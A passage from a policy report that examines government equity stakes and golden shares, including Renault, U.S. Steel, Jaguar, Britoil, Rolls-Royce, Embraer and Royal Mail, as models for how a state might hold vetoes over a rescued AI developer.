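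Some AI developers limit ordinary shareholders in other ways. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave its non-profit foundation the right to appoint the company's directors, and Anthropic created a trust that can elect a majority of its board. Under those arrangements, a government that bought 10% of either company would have little say over who runs it.

### How France won a vote at Renault

A minority stake can decide a vote when the rules require a large majority. France passed a law in 2014 that doubled the votes of shares in listed companies if the same investor had held them in registered form for at least two years. Shareholders could opt out by a two-thirds majority. Renault's board proposed to opt out at the annual meeting on 30 April 2015. The French state, which owned 15% of the carmaker, opposed the proposal because it wanted the double votes.

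Three weeks before the meeting, the government announced that it would buy up to 14 million more shares for as much as €1.2 billion. This raised its stake to 19.7%. Renault's Japanese partner, Nissan, owned another 15% but could not vote its shares, so the state had about 23% of the usable votes. At a turnout of 70%, that would be about a third of the votes cast, enough or nearly enough for the state to block the proposal alone. The opt-out failed because its roughly 60% of the vote fell short of the majority it needed.

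The victory alarmed Nissan, which feared that the French government would gain influence over its alliance with Renault. In December 2015 the state agreed to limit its votes on most routine matters to between 17.9% and 20%, while keeping its full votes for some major decisions. It sold the extra shares in 2017.

France succeeded because the matter went to shareholders, the board needed two thirds of the votes, and the government could buy more shares before the meeting. None of these conditions would normally hold for the release of an AI model. Even in a dispute over a charter change, a state that relies on buying shares would have to pay much more for them after the company has recovered.

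### Other American stakes

The government agreed to take stakes in several companies in 2025 and 2026, including Intel. The table lists some of the others, but not the U.S. Steel golden share.

| Company | Announced | Department | What the government agreed to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP Materials (rare earths) | July 2025 | Defense | Preferred stock and a warrant, together equal to about 15% |
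| Lithium Americas (lithium mining) | September 2025 | Energy | Warrants for 5% of the company and 5% of its main mining project |
| Trilogy Metals (mining) | October 2025 | Defense | 10%, with warrants for a further 7.5% |
| Vulcan Elements (magnets) | November 2025 | Commerce | $50 million of shares |
| xLight (lasers for chipmaking) | December 2025 | Commerce | Shares in return for up to $150 million |
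| USA Rare Earth (mining and magnets) | January 2026 | Commerce | About 10%, with warrants |
| L3Harris's missile business | January 2026 | Defense | $1 billion of preferred stock that can become ordinary shares |
| SandboxAQ (AI for materials research) | 2026 | Commerce | Shares in return for a $500 million award |

The terms of the warrants vary. The Energy Department can buy its Lithium Americas shares for one cent each, so its warrants are worth almost as much as the shares. A one-cent warrant tied to an asset sale would impose a cost from the day of the rescue, whereas Intel's warrant imposes none when its shares trade below $20. The extra Trilogy warrants depend on the completion of a road to the company's mining district in Alaska, so they reward the government for a project's success rather than compensating it for an asset sale, as Intel's warrant does.

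### How the state's ownership ends

Governments that rescue companies usually plan to sell their shares once the companies recover. The US Treasury did this with General Motors, and the British Treasury did it with Royal Bank of Scotland (now NatWest).

| | General Motors | RBS/NatWest |
|---|---|---|
| Public money put in | $49.5 billion | £45.5 billion |
| State's largest stake | 60.8% | About 84%, partly in non-voting shares |
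| First sale of shares | November 2010 | August 2015 |
| State's stake falls below half | November 2010 | March 2022 |
| Last sale of shares | December 2013 | May 2025 |
| Money recovered | About $39 billion | About £35 billion |
| Loss | About $10.5 billion | About £10.5 billion |

Both governments were trying to prevent a wider economic collapse, so these losses do not mean that the rescues failed. They do show that a state will sell its shares without recovering its money. The governments also held their shares for very different lengths of time. The US Treasury sold its last GM shares less than four and a half years after the company came out of bankruptcy, while the British government owned part of RBS for more than sixteen years.

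The US government owned a majority of GM's shares but chose not to run the company. The White House announced in 2009 that it would vote only on directors and major corporate events. That November, GM's board cancelled the planned sale of its European subsidiary Opel, which angered the German government. American officials said they had played no part in the decision. In December 2012 GM bought 200 million of its shares back from the Treasury for $5.5 billion. As part of the deal, the Treasury gave up some of its remaining controls, including a ban on corporate jets.

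The Intel stake has so far been much more profitable. By Phillips' figures, it was worth about $61 billion at the June 2026 peak and about $24 billion in early November. At the 4 December price, it was worth about $26 billion. A gain that large gives a future administration a reason to sell, and any votes attached to the shares would pass to the buyers. Intel warned investors in 2025 that the government's stake might discourage other companies from making deals with Intel. Any such informal influence would also weaken as the government sold.

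A special right can end even sooner than an ordinary stake. In 2009 the British Treasury took a single "dividend access share" in RBS, which entitled it to a large extra dividend ahead of ordinary shareholders. In 2014 RBS agreed to pay about £1.5 billion to retire the share so that it could pay normal dividends again. It made the last payment in March 2016, nine years before the government sold its remaining ordinary shares.

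## Taking one share with vetoes: the U.S. Steel deal

The U.S. government made a golden share in U.S. Steel a condition of approving Nippon Steel's $14.9 billion takeover in June 2025, as part of the companies' national security agreement. Bauerle Danzman (2025) pointed out in *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his ‘golden share’?* that the government put no money into the company and will earn no return. U.S. Steel was not close to failure. It made a profit of $384 million in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nippon Steel’s Acquisition of U.S. Steel* (2026), although its managers said it needed a new owner to keep all its operations going.

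The drafting is still useful for a rescue, because these companies also needed something only the government could give them. The charter is public, and officials have already relied on it. It contains the first golden share the US government has ever held, according to the Harvard Law Review's *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* (2026).

The takeover made the vetoes easier to obtain than in a rescue. U.S. Steel's old shareholders approved the sale in April 2024, more than a year before the golden share existed, and were bought out for $55 a share in cash. Nippon Steel now owns the whole company, so it alone bears the burden of the vetoes. The shareholders of a rescued AI developer would mostly keep their shares, so they would have a reason to fight the vetoes.

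### The charter, clause by clause

U.S. Steel issued a single share of Class G preferred stock (the G stands for gold). *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) describes it as nontransferable, with no dividends and no votes beyond its special rights. The government can appoint and remove one independent director. According to an unnamed source in Fortune (2025), the president can also reject candidates for the other two independent seats.

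The vetoes are in Article VI of the charter that U.S. Steel filed in June 2025, which Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces. The company needs written consent for ten kinds of decision. Plant closures take up two rows in the table because they have two end dates.

| Decision that needs consent | Veto ends | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Change the charter | No date | Changes that the security agreement provides for |
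| Change the company's name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or incorporate abroad | No date | None |
| Reduce, waive or delay scheduled investment | No date, but the schedule runs to 2028 | The company must first receive its permits, on an expedited basis |
| Close, idle or sell Granite City Works | 18 June 2027 | Temporary idling; events beyond the company's control |
| Close, idle or sell any other production site | 18 June 2035 | The same |
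| Disregard the monitoring departments' recommendations on trade actions | No date | None |
| Make a material acquisition of a US business that competes with the company or its suppliers | No date | None |
| Let average spot prices over six months fall below 85% of a market index | No date | None |
| Accept direct financial aid from the Japanese government | No date | Loans on commercial terms from state lenders; aid for research in Japan |
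| Cut employees' base salaries | 18 June 2030 | None |
| Materially change how it obtains raw materials and steel in the US | No date | Changes intended to benefit the company, its operations or its customers |

The share is perpetual, but the vetoes over plants and pay expire. Suppose the example company in the first section, which recovered after three years, had accepted vetoes with the same time limits. When it recovered, the two-year veto over one site would already have ended, the veto over pay would have had two years left, and the veto over other sites would have had seven. The veto over investment cuts would have had little effect, because the company would already have spent most of the money. Only the vetoes without an end date would last as long as the share, and some of those, such as the one over the company's name, cover decisions that a recovered company may never want to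 make.

Two of the vetoes work as orders. Unless the president agrees otherwise, U.S. Steel may not "fail to follow" the Treasury and Commerce departments' recommendations on trade actions, such as complaints about cheap imports, so it must follow them. It also may not reduce or delay its scheduled $10.8 billion investment, so it must invest. A government could use the same double negative to make an AI developer keep paying for a safety team.

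Other items are weaker than they look. One sets a floor on U.S. Steel's average spot price, which would be about $735 a short ton if the steel index averaged $865, its approximate level in June 2025. But spot sales made up only 24% of the company's sales from its flat-rolled business and 44% from its mini mills, which melt scrap (S&P Global, 2025). The veto over raw materials exempts any change intended to benefit the company, and managers can describe almost any change that way.

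The list also has gaps. Two days before the takeover closed, Bauerle Danzman expected the share to give the government full control over any future sale of U.S. Steel. None of the ten items clearly does, because they cover the sale of a mill but not a decision by Nippon Steel to sell its shares in the whole company. The companies also announced a veto over moving production or jobs abroad, but Article VI does not list it separately.

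The national security agreement may cover both points, but it is confidential. Article XII of that agreement also contains the terms of an exception to the ban on changing the charter. A possible buyer, a lender or a member of Congress can therefore read the vetoes but not find out how the company might remove them. A government rescuing an AI developer might have good reasons to keep some technical details secret, but it should put the vetoes and the rules for ending them in the charter.

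### What happens if the company acts without consent

Article VI makes any act without the required consent "null and void ab initio, ultra vires and of no force or effect", meaning the act never had legal effect because the company had no power to do it. This strongly protects against the sale of a mill without consent, because the buyer's lawyers would find the rule in the public charter and would not let their client pay until the president or his designee had signed.

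The rule is much less effective against acts that are not legal transactions. A court can void a sale, but declaring a shutdown void would not restart a furnace. If U.S. Steel kept its prices too low for six months, it would be hard to say which of its many sales were void, and customers would already have used the steel. The rule also doesn't help when the company fails to act. Bauerle Danzman asked how the government would make Nippon Steel invest the promised money if a weak market left the company short of cash, and she judged the government's means of enforcement "relatively weak".

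Nippon Steel has a further reason to comply, because defying a veto over one mill could put its ownership of all of U.S. Steel at risk. The White House's 13 June 2025 order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, prohibits the takeover unless the companies sign the security agreement and "remain in compliance thereafter". Trump also reserved the power to issue further orders.

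In a domestic rescue, the government would have no such approval to withdraw. It could instead demand immediate repayment of the rescue money after a breach. That threat would deter a company in its first year, but a recovered company could borrow the money from private lenders and repay it.

### A veto in one man's name

While Donald Trump is president, U.S. Steel needs the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee". At any other time, it needs the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments, which monitor the security agreement. The article does not mention future presidents, but Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) reports that a White House official told CNBC that future presidents could hold the veto themselves or choose someone else to use it.

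David McCall, then president of the United Steelworkers union, said that Trump had "assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation". Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer who once served on the committee that reviews foreign takeovers, considers Trump's personal role mostly a matter of image. He argues in *The Nippon-U.S. Steel Deal, a Golden Share, and Magic Beans* that the committee reports to the president, who could exercise the committee's powers under any such agreement.

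Heifetz is right that the president would win a disagreement with his own departments. But the personal wording still creates practical problems, because a company must know whose signature makes a decision valid. If a future president approved a plant closure but the two departments had not signed, the closure would be void under the June charter, despite what the White House official told CNBC. Read literally, the clause may require both departments to sign, so either could block a decision the other supported.

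Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, cleared up part of the uncertainty on 20 November. He designated William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, to exercise the consent rights. He also appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director. Both men keep these roles for as long as they work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. If Kimmitt resigned, U.S. Steel would have to seek the president's consent until he chose a replacement.

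Shapiro's appointment also makes it questionable to call his seat "independent", as the companies did. As a director he owes a duty to U.S. Steel, but his employer may want to block the other directors' plans. He could warn the government early about a decision that needs consent, but only if confidentiality rules allow it.

Trump's letter made it unclear who owns the share. He wrote that "I, President Donald J. Trump, hold" it, whereas Friedman and colleagues describe it as issued to the US government. If the government owns the share, it doesn't have to change hands when he leaves office, but if he holds it personally, a nontransferable share will somehow have to pass to the next holder. The letter also cites a sixth version of the charter, with the designee's powers in Article IV, so U.S. Steel had replaced the June document within five months.

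The U.S. Steel charter limits whom the president may choose as his designee. S&P Global found that it bars anyone connected with Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace U.S. Steel's leadership, and names three people who may not serve. An AI developer's charter would need a broader rule barring anyone with a financial interest in a competitor, because every request for consent could reveal an unreleased model or a planned deal. The charter should also give the veto to an office, such as the secretary of commerce, so that the power passes automatically to each new officeholder.

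### Granite City: a threat was enough

Granite City Works in Illinois stopped making iron in 2023 but continued to process steel slabs. In September 2025, less than three months after the takeover, U.S. Steel planned to end that work too. It told the workers that the plant would close in November but that they would still be paid. The plant had 800 employees, according to the Harvard Law Review.

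The charter barred U.S. Steel from closing, idling or selling the plant before June 2027 without consent, but it exempted "Temporary Idling". U.S. Steel might have argued that a plant that had no steel but kept all its workers on the payroll was only temporarily idle, but it never tested that argument in court.

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick learned of the plan, he called the company's chief executive, David Burritt. Lutnick said he would not allow operations to stop and that Trump would use the golden share, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised by Fortune (2025). Lutnick also told CNBC that paying people at a plant that did not operate was "nonsense".

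U.S. Steel backed down on 19 September. A spokesperson said the company would supply Granite City with slabs "indefinitely", as AIST, a steel industry association, reported in *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025). Many accounts, including that headline, describe this as a use of the veto. The reports describe a telephone call and a threat but do not mention a written refusal.

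The threat was credible partly because the charter named the plant and gave a date, so Burritt could not easily claim that the veto didn't apply. But U.S. Steel also had other reasons to avoid a quarrel. Its new owner had just spent $14.9 billion on a purchase that depended on continued compliance, and the company benefited from the administration's tariffs on imported steel. Granite City is therefore good evidence that a precise veto works while a company needs the government, but much weaker evidence that one would work on a company that has recovered and wants nothing more from the state.

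In December 2025 U.S. Steel went further and decided to restart the plant's idle blast furnace. The government could not have used a veto to order the restart, and the tariffs may have given the company a commercial reason for it. The Congressional Research Service noted that Nippon Steel had not publicly considered this investment at the time of the takeover, and that money spent on older plants may leave less for newer technology. A veto over closures can therefore influence for years where a company invests, even if the government never formally uses it.

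The promise to supply slabs "indefinitely" is not tied to any legal date, and the veto over Granite City ends on 18 June 2027. After that, U.S. Steel can close the plant without anyone's approval, unless the confidential agreement provides otherwise.

### What the union gained and did not gain

The United Steelworkers' 2026 contract talks were an early test of whether the golden share protected workers. The union began negotiating with U.S. Steel and its rival Cleveland-Cliffs in July, and on 23 July U.S. Steel offered a five-year contract with an 18% pay rise. The old contracts ran out around the start of September, and the parties extended them for 30 days while they kept talking, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a republished Bloomberg Law article.

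Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, told Bloomberg Law that the share gave the union leverage over matters that are hard to bargain for. The president can already block plant closures, for example, so the union did not have to give up as much pay to get that protection. Labour experts thought the union might use those terms to press Cleveland-Cliffs, which has no golden share, for similar promises. When one of the two companies settles, the other usually accepts similar conditions to avoid a strike that would hit it alone.

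The share does not, however, address the union's main objection to the takeover, which was the fear that Nippon Steel would move work from unionized mills in Pennsylvania to U.S. Steel's largely non-union mill in Arkansas. In June 2025 the union said the golden share would not prevent this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations*. The charter protects production sites from closure, but it does not set a minimum amount of work or number of jobs at each one. U.S. Steel could keep a Pennsylvania mill open and put its new investment elsewhere, as long as it followed the agreed schedule. In 2024, before the takeover, 72% of its capital spending went to its mini mills.

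The end dates also limited what the union could rely on. If a five-year contract began in September 2026, the Granite City veto would end in its first year, and the veto over cuts to base salaries would end more than a year before the contract expired in September 2031. The salary clause does not mention health care, one of the union's priorities. Roxanne Brown, who became the union's president in March 2026, also wanted guarantees on employment and investment, which the union could enforce itself.

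The union cannot enforce the golden share, because only the government can refuse consent. Velazquez called the share a "wild card" in the hands of a president who does not define himself by support for unions. Labour experts told Bloomberg Law that the vetoes might make U.S. Steel hesitate to promise higher wages and better health care, because it would need government approval to change its investment plans in a downturn.

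The users and employees of a rescued AI developer would be in the same position as the steelworkers. If the government wants them to rely on a veto, it must give them their own right, such as the right to demand a written explanation when the government consents to a decision that affects them.

### Drafting a consent right for a rescue

The Harvard Law Review article argues that a golden share is better than fixed prohibitions because the company can make a case to the government for an exception. That flexibility is valuable in AI, where a restriction that makes sense at the time of the rescue may be pointless three years later. But it also makes precise drafting more important, because the company and the government will negotiate over the meaning of any vague term.

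A clause for an AI developer could improve on U.S. Steel's veto over moving the company abroad:

> Until 1 January 2040, the company shall not incorporate outside the United States, or move its principal research office there, without the written consent of the Secretary of Commerce. The company shall request consent at least 60 days in advance. The Secretary's right continues after the company has repaid all public assistance. Any transaction made without consent is void, and a court may order the company to stop or reverse the move.

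"Principal research office" would need a definition, perhaps the office with the most research staff. Without one, the company could keep a small office in San Francisco, call it the principal one and move the researchers to London. U.S. Steel's list has the same weakness where it protects mills but not the amount of work done in them. The best item on the list names Granite City, so nobody has to argue about which plant it means.

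The secretary of commerce holds the right in this clause regardless of who is president. The 60 days' notice gives officials time to examine a request, and the consent clause in U.S. Steel's June charter does not guarantee them that time. In return, a company might reasonably ask that silence count as consent after a set period. The government should accept that only if the period starts when it has received all the information it needs. Otherwise the company could get consent by submitting a vague request and waiting for the period to end.

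The share's end date should come well after the company's likely recovery. A two-year veto like the one over U.S. Steel's Granite City plant would expire before the example company recovered, so it would protect the state only while the company still needed the state's goodwill. If the date is 10 or 15 years away, the company's managers may also prefer waiting for it to a long lawsuit. If the danger has no foreseeable end, the government can leave out the date, but it should expect the company to keep asking for the share back.

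The clause's final sentence goes beyond U.S. Steel's rule that acts without consent are void. It lets the government ask a judge to stop the company before it moves. This is more useful than having the move declared void afterward, because a court could order researchers' equipment back to California but could not force the researchers to return.

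## What became of special shares once the companies recovered

The U.S. Steel share has existed only since June 2025, so nobody yet knows how its vetoes will work over decades. Britain has a much longer record, because its governments kept golden shares, or special shares, in many of the dozens of state-owned companies they sold in the 1980s and 1990s. The state had acquired both Rolls-Royce and Jaguar through rescues. It gave up its special share in Jaguar after five years but still holds the one in Rolls-Royce.

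### A £1 share and a 15% limit

The typical special share had a face value of £1 and belonged to a minister. Its power came from the company's articles of association. Shareholders could ordinarily remove a rule against takeovers from the articles with 75% of the votes cast. To prevent this, the articles listed certain rules and treated any change to them as a change to the special share's rights, which required the minister's written consent.

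The most common of these rules stopped any investor, or group acting together, from holding more than 15% of the voting shares. If a buyer went over the limit, the directors could suspend the votes on the extra shares and force their sale. The minister had to act only if somebody asked to change the rule. Some articles also required consent for large disposals of assets, and a few restricted foreign ownership or the nationality of directors.

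In December 1989 the trade and industry secretary, Nicholas Ridley, told MPs that special shares without an end date protected national security, while time-limited ones protected an industry that was "trying to convalesce" from state ownership until it could compete (Hansard, 1989). Of the six special shares he held, those in British Steel and Jaguar were time-limited, and those in British Telecom, Cable and Wireless, British Aerospace and Rolls-Royce had no end date.

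The time-limited shares delayed takeovers but did not make the companies less attractive to buyers. The special shares in the twelve regional electricity companies of England and Wales expired in March 1995, and buyers had taken over eleven of the companies within little more than two years. A share still in force could stop a bid. In 1996 ministers made clear that they would use their share in the generator National Power against a takeover by Southern Company, an American utility, and no takeover followed.

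### Jaguar: given up fourteen months early

The British government rescued the carmaker British Leyland in 1975 and floated its luxury arm, Jaguar, as a separate company in 1984. Jaguar's special share protected a 15% limit on any one shareholding. In an answer recorded in Hansard (1986), a minister said the share was meant to shield Jaguar from unwelcome bids "in its formative years" and would end on 31 December 1990.

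By the autumn of 1989, Ford and General Motors were both interested in Jaguar. On 31 October Ridley announced that he would agree to remove the limit if Jaguar's shareholders voted for the change by the necessary 75%. According to *Britain Eases Curb On Jaguar* (Prokesch, 1989), the announcement surprised Jaguar. Ridley told MPs that he had informed the managers beforehand but had not consulted them.

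Two days later Ford announced that it would buy the whole company for almost $2.38 billion (£1.6 billion). Jaguar's chairman, Sir John Egan, had preferred to sell General Motors a large stake, short of a takeover, as Prokesch (1989) reported in *Ford to Buy Jaguar for $2.38 Billion*. Ridley had said he wanted to let the board and shareholders decide, but removing the limit weakened the board's position because Ford could now offer to buy all the shareholders' shares.

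The opposition's trade spokesman, Bryan Gould, asked why Ridley had not first used the share to obtain promises from the bidders. In the Hansard (1989) report of the October debate, Ridley answered partly on principle, because he thought the board should decide how to protect the company. He added that the share would expire at the end of the following year, after which he would have no power over any bid, and that it had never given the government control over the location of plants, research or new models. In December he confirmed that he had received no assurances from Ford before giving up the limit.

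Ridley could probably have got something in return, because fourteen months was still long enough to obstruct a bidder in a hurry. But he was right that a buyer could wait, just as Intel can wait out its warrant, and that the government would have less to bargain with each month.

Ridley also gave two different accounts of Jaguar's health. In October he said its finances and technology were widely perceived to need strengthening. In December he said that Jaguar had "abundantly met" the condition of recovery when he waived the share. No published test defined recovery, so he could cite the company's weakness to justify letting Ford in and its strength to justify ending the protection. A rescue agreement that ends a veto once the company has "recovered" would give a later minister the same freedom, unless it defines recovery by something measurable, such as two years of borrowing without a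 state guarantee.

### Britoil: a veto exchanged for promises

Britoil owned North Sea oilfields that had belonged to a state company. Its special share was stronger than Jaguar's because the government could keep control of the board even if somebody else owned most of the ordinary shares. When BP bid £2.27 billion for Britoil in December 1987, the Treasury said it would use the share to stop any bidder from controlling the board, according to NZPA-Reuter's *B.P. bid rejected*.

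BP kept buying Britoil shares anyway. In January 1988 the Labour politician John Smith complained that the special share had not been the "formidable deterrent" ministers had promised (Hansard, 1988). He said it was meant to deter a bid, not to modify the consequences of a takeover. By late February BP owned about 80% of Britoil but still needed the government's cooperation to run it.

The chancellor, Nigel Lawson, announced a settlement on 23 February. BP gave a series of undertakings, which he summarised in a statement to the Commons (Hansard, 1988):

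- It would try to increase the recoverable reserves in Britoil's fields by at least 5%.
- It planned to spend £300 million to £325 million a year on North Sea exploration by 1990, compared with about £200 million for the two companies in 1988.
- It would run the combined British business from Glasgow, and the takeover would not reduce the total number of employees in Glasgow and Aberdeen.
- It would agree the choice of Britoil's chairman and most of its non-executive directors with the government.

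In return, the government would not use the special share as long as BP kept its promises. If BP broke them, Lawson said, ministers could dismiss the entire Britoil board and appoint another. The threat was powerful but clumsy, since few ministers would replace a whole board over a missed drilling target.

The arrangement lasted 29 months. The Commons Energy Committee examined BP's record and recommended that the government keep the share for the time being. The committee was not convinced that BP had acted in the spirit of its assurances on employment. According to McGregor in the Glasgow Herald, the government took a softer line in its reply and seemed to be preparing to give up the share.

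On 20 July 1990 the energy minister, Peter Morrison, announced that the government would redeem its special share in Britoil because BP had kept all its assurances. He told MPs that Britoil's reserves had risen by 24.5% and that BP employed about 500 more people than in 1988. BP also planned 87 wells in 1990. The opposition's Frank Dobson objected that BP was counting wells in areas it had since sold. Morrison's breakdown, in Hansard (1990), listed ten of the 87 under another company, Oryx. He argued that BP had kept its promise because those wells would still go ahead.

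BP's exploration promises covered the period up to 1990. When asked what he could do if drilling fell in 1991, Morrison replied that BP would be free to operate like any other international oil company. The government received no payment for its share. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, said he had not considered selling it to BP because only a minister or the Treasury Solicitor, a senior government lawyer, could hold it (Hansard, 1990). That rule alone did not stop ministers from asking for money or longer promises in exchange for redeeming the share.

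Lawson still got more from BP than Ridley got from Ford. BP had spent heavily on a company it could not fully control, and waiting would not have solved its problem because the Britoil share had no end date approaching. This is another reason to give a special share a distant end date or none, even if the government expects to trade the veto away. Promises made in exchange for the veto also need to last as long as the state's concern, which in Britoil's case went well beyond 1990.

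### Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems: shares that survived

Rolls-Royce failed in February 1971, mainly because of the cost of developing a new jet engine. The government nationalised its aero-engine business to protect defence and aviation, and floated the company in 1987. The company had clearly recovered by 2025, when it made an underlying operating profit of almost £3.5 billion and spent £1 billion buying back its own shares. But the business and trade secretary still holds one special share in it.

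Rolls-Royce's *Annual Report 2025* sets out the share's present terms. Under the most important one, Rolls-Royce needs the minister's consent to dispose of all or a material part of its nuclear propulsion business to anyone outside the group. That business makes the reactors for the Royal Navy's submarines. The same restriction covers all or a material part of the whole group's assets. Connected transactions are counted together, so Rolls-Royce cannot avoid the rule by selling a protected business to the same buyer in small pieces.

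Rolls-Royce's articles also limit any one foreign shareholder to 15% of the votes. The company cannot change its rules on foreign holdings, disposals or directors' nationality without the minister's consent. The government, through the Treasury Solicitor, can end the arrangement at any time by redeeming the share for its face value of £1, but Rolls-Royce has no right to end it.

These terms leave the managers free to run most of the business. The minister cannot use the share to choose which engines they develop or to stop them selling a small division. In July 2025, for example, Rolls-Royce completed the sale of its business in propellers and other naval propulsion equipment, which is separate from its submarine reactor business.

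BAE Systems, Britain's largest defence contractor, was not rescued in the same sense. It grew out of British Aerospace, which the government formed in 1977 by nationalising several aircraft makers and sold in stages in the 1980s. BAE's special share protects rules that prevent any one foreign investor from holding more than 15% of the votes and require most directors, including the chief executive, to be British.

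The government loosened the terms for both companies over time. At first their articles also limited the total share that foreign investors could own. In 1985 British Aerospace asked the government to raise its limit. Ridley agreed only in August 1989, after discussions with the European Commission, and raised the limit for both companies (Hansard, 1989). Later governments raised it again and then abolished it, but kept the 15% limit on each foreign investor. The companies could therefore raise money from investors around the world, while the government could still stop any one of them from gaining control.

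The British government uses export licences to control which countries may buy BAE's weapons. Its special share in the company does not give it that power, and the licences apply to every British arms maker, whether or not it has a special share. Officials who want a say over an AI developer's foreign customers might likewise do better with a general law, and keep the share for decisions that no such law covers.

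### Embraer: military programmes and the sale to Boeing

Brazil's golden share in the aircraft maker Embraer comes closer than any of these British shares to regulating what a company does with its technology. The government founded Embraer in 1969 and sold control of it in 1994, after years of losses. Embraer recovered by building successful regional jets, and it is now the world's third-largest maker of commercial jets, behind Airbus and Boeing. The government kept one share with vetoes over:

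- creating or changing military programmes, even those that do not involve Brazil;
- training other parties in technology for military programmes;
- stopping the supply of spare parts or maintenance for military aircraft;
- transferring control of the company;
- changing its name, logo or corporate purpose.

The veto over training matters because a company can give away military know-how without selling a factory or a patent, just by sending engineers to teach another company's staff. A rule limited to "disposals", like the one at Rolls-Royce, might not cover this.

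In 2018 Boeing agreed to buy 80% of Embraer's commercial aircraft business, at a price later set at $4.2 billion. The Brazilian government had made clear that it would not accept a foreign takeover of all of Embraer, so the companies agreed to divide the business. Embraer would move its commercial jets into a new company controlled by Boeing and keep most of its defence work in the old company, where the golden share would still apply. The two companies also planned a separate venture, 51% owned by Embraer, to sell Embraer's military transport aircraft.

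President Jair Bolsonaro took office on 1 January 2019 and at first expressed doubts about the deal, partly because its terms might let Boeing buy the remaining 20% later. On 10 January his government said it would not use its veto. Shareholders approved the deal the following month. Boeing withdrew in April 2020, arguing that Embraer had not met the conditions, which Embraer denied.

The veto influenced the design of the sale because Boeing knew which activities the government would refuse to give up, but Brazil was still about to lose control of the commercial business when Boeing withdrew. The agreement also depended on separating civilian jets from military ones. That would be harder for an AI developer whose model both wrote software for banks and planned operations for the armed forces, since selling the commercial business might mean handing over the model.

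### Royal Mail: a permanent veto over a few decisions

The newest British example came from a takeover rather than a rescue. EP Group, owned by the Czech billionaire Daniel Křetínský, agreed in 2024 to buy Royal Mail's parent company. The government had kept no special share when it privatised the postal service in 2013, but it asked for one in this takeover. Pohanka reports in *Czech becomes chairman of Royal Mail board after completing takeover* that EP completed the purchase in early June 2025 and issued the share.

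A minister told the Commons that the special share in Royal Mail would remain in place "in perpetuity", even if the company changed hands again (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The share's scope is narrow. EP Group's *Deed of Undertaking* (2024) requires Royal Mail to get consent before moving its headquarters, centre of operations or tax residence out of Britain, or changing the terms of the share. City AM's *‘Czech Sphinx’ Royal Mail takeover signed off by government and unions* reported that the government could also veto changes of ownership, but the deed does not list this among its consent rights.

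The vetoes also do not apply after a "Material Adverse Tax Change", which means new and unfair British taxes that seriously harm Royal Mail's finances and do not fall on its competitors in the same way. Royal Mail's board decides whether this has happened, although it must act reasonably and take independent advice. If it decides that it has, the company may redeem the share, which ministers had described as permanent.

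Another clause protects outsiders who deal with Royal Mail. They do not have to check whether the company has obtained consent, and the vetoes do not limit its legal capacity to make agreements with them. By contrast, the U.S. Steel charter declares acts without consent void. The government could ask a court to hold Royal Mail to its articles or EP to its deed, but a buyer or landlord abroad would have a good argument for keeping its contract.

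EP made wider promises in the deed. For example, it agreed not to transfer assets that Royal Mail needs for its nationwide delivery service unless Royal Mail keeps access to them on market terms. For five years, it may not take most kinds of payment out of Royal Mail unless the company's debt is low enough and its delivery record has improved. But EP's obligations generally end when it sells control, and only a buyer within the first five years must take on the deed, for the rest of that period. After that, the consent rights over headquarters and tax would still bind Royal Mail, but the promise about delivery assets would not bind its new owner.

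The share has not helped with Royal Mail's main problem, which is late post. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the company had missed its delivery targets for first-class and second-class post in every year from 2021–22 to 2025–26 (Westminster Brief's *Royal Mail*, 2026). In early November the business secretary met the owners and the postal workers' union and told the company to improve its service, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *Update on Government Meeting on Royal Mail & Next Steps in CWU Campaign* (2026). The postal regulator could fine the company, but the share gave the business secretary no veto that would make it deliver letters on time.

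### Did defence rights last while takeover protection ended?

The table sorts these shares, and a few others, by what happened to them.

| Fate | Company | What the share mainly protected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | British Steel | 15% limit on any shareholder | Ended in December 1993 |
| Expired | Regional electricity companies | 15% limit on any shareholder | Ended in March 1995 |
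| Waived | Jaguar | 15% limit on any shareholder | Given up in 1989, before its end date |
| Redeemed | Britoil | Government control of the board after a takeover | Ended in 1990 |
| Redeemed | British Telecom | 15% limit on any shareholder | Ended in 1997 |
| Redeemed | National Grid Transco, Scottish Power and three other energy companies | 15% limit on any shareholder; some disposals | Government announced redemption in 2004 |
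| Kept in part | British Energy | 15% limit; sale of nuclear stations | Cut back in 2004 to national security |
| Kept | Rolls-Royce | Nuclear business; large disposals; 15% limit on a foreign holder | Still in force |
| Kept | BAE Systems | 15% limit on a foreign holder; British directors | Still in force |
| Kept | Embraer | Military programmes; transfer of control | Still in force |
| Kept | Royal Mail | Headquarters and tax residence | In force since 2025 |

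One explanation is that narrow rights connected with defence lasted, while general protection from takeover did not. The best evidence is British Energy, which ran most of Britain's nuclear power stations. The company almost ran out of money in 2002 and survived on government loans. During its restructuring in 2004, ministers decided to keep only two of the special share's rights, which required government consent for anyone to own more than 15% of the company and for the sale of a nuclear station. They also proposed that the government could refuse consent only on national security grounds.

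Ministers gave up the special share's general powers over British Energy's commercial operations. According to a statement in Hansard (2004), these rights "have not protected" the government's financial interest in the company. The government would instead rely on contracts to make British Energy contribute to the cost of its nuclear liabilities. Ministers were choosing between rights in the same company at the same time, so differences between companies cannot explain their choice.

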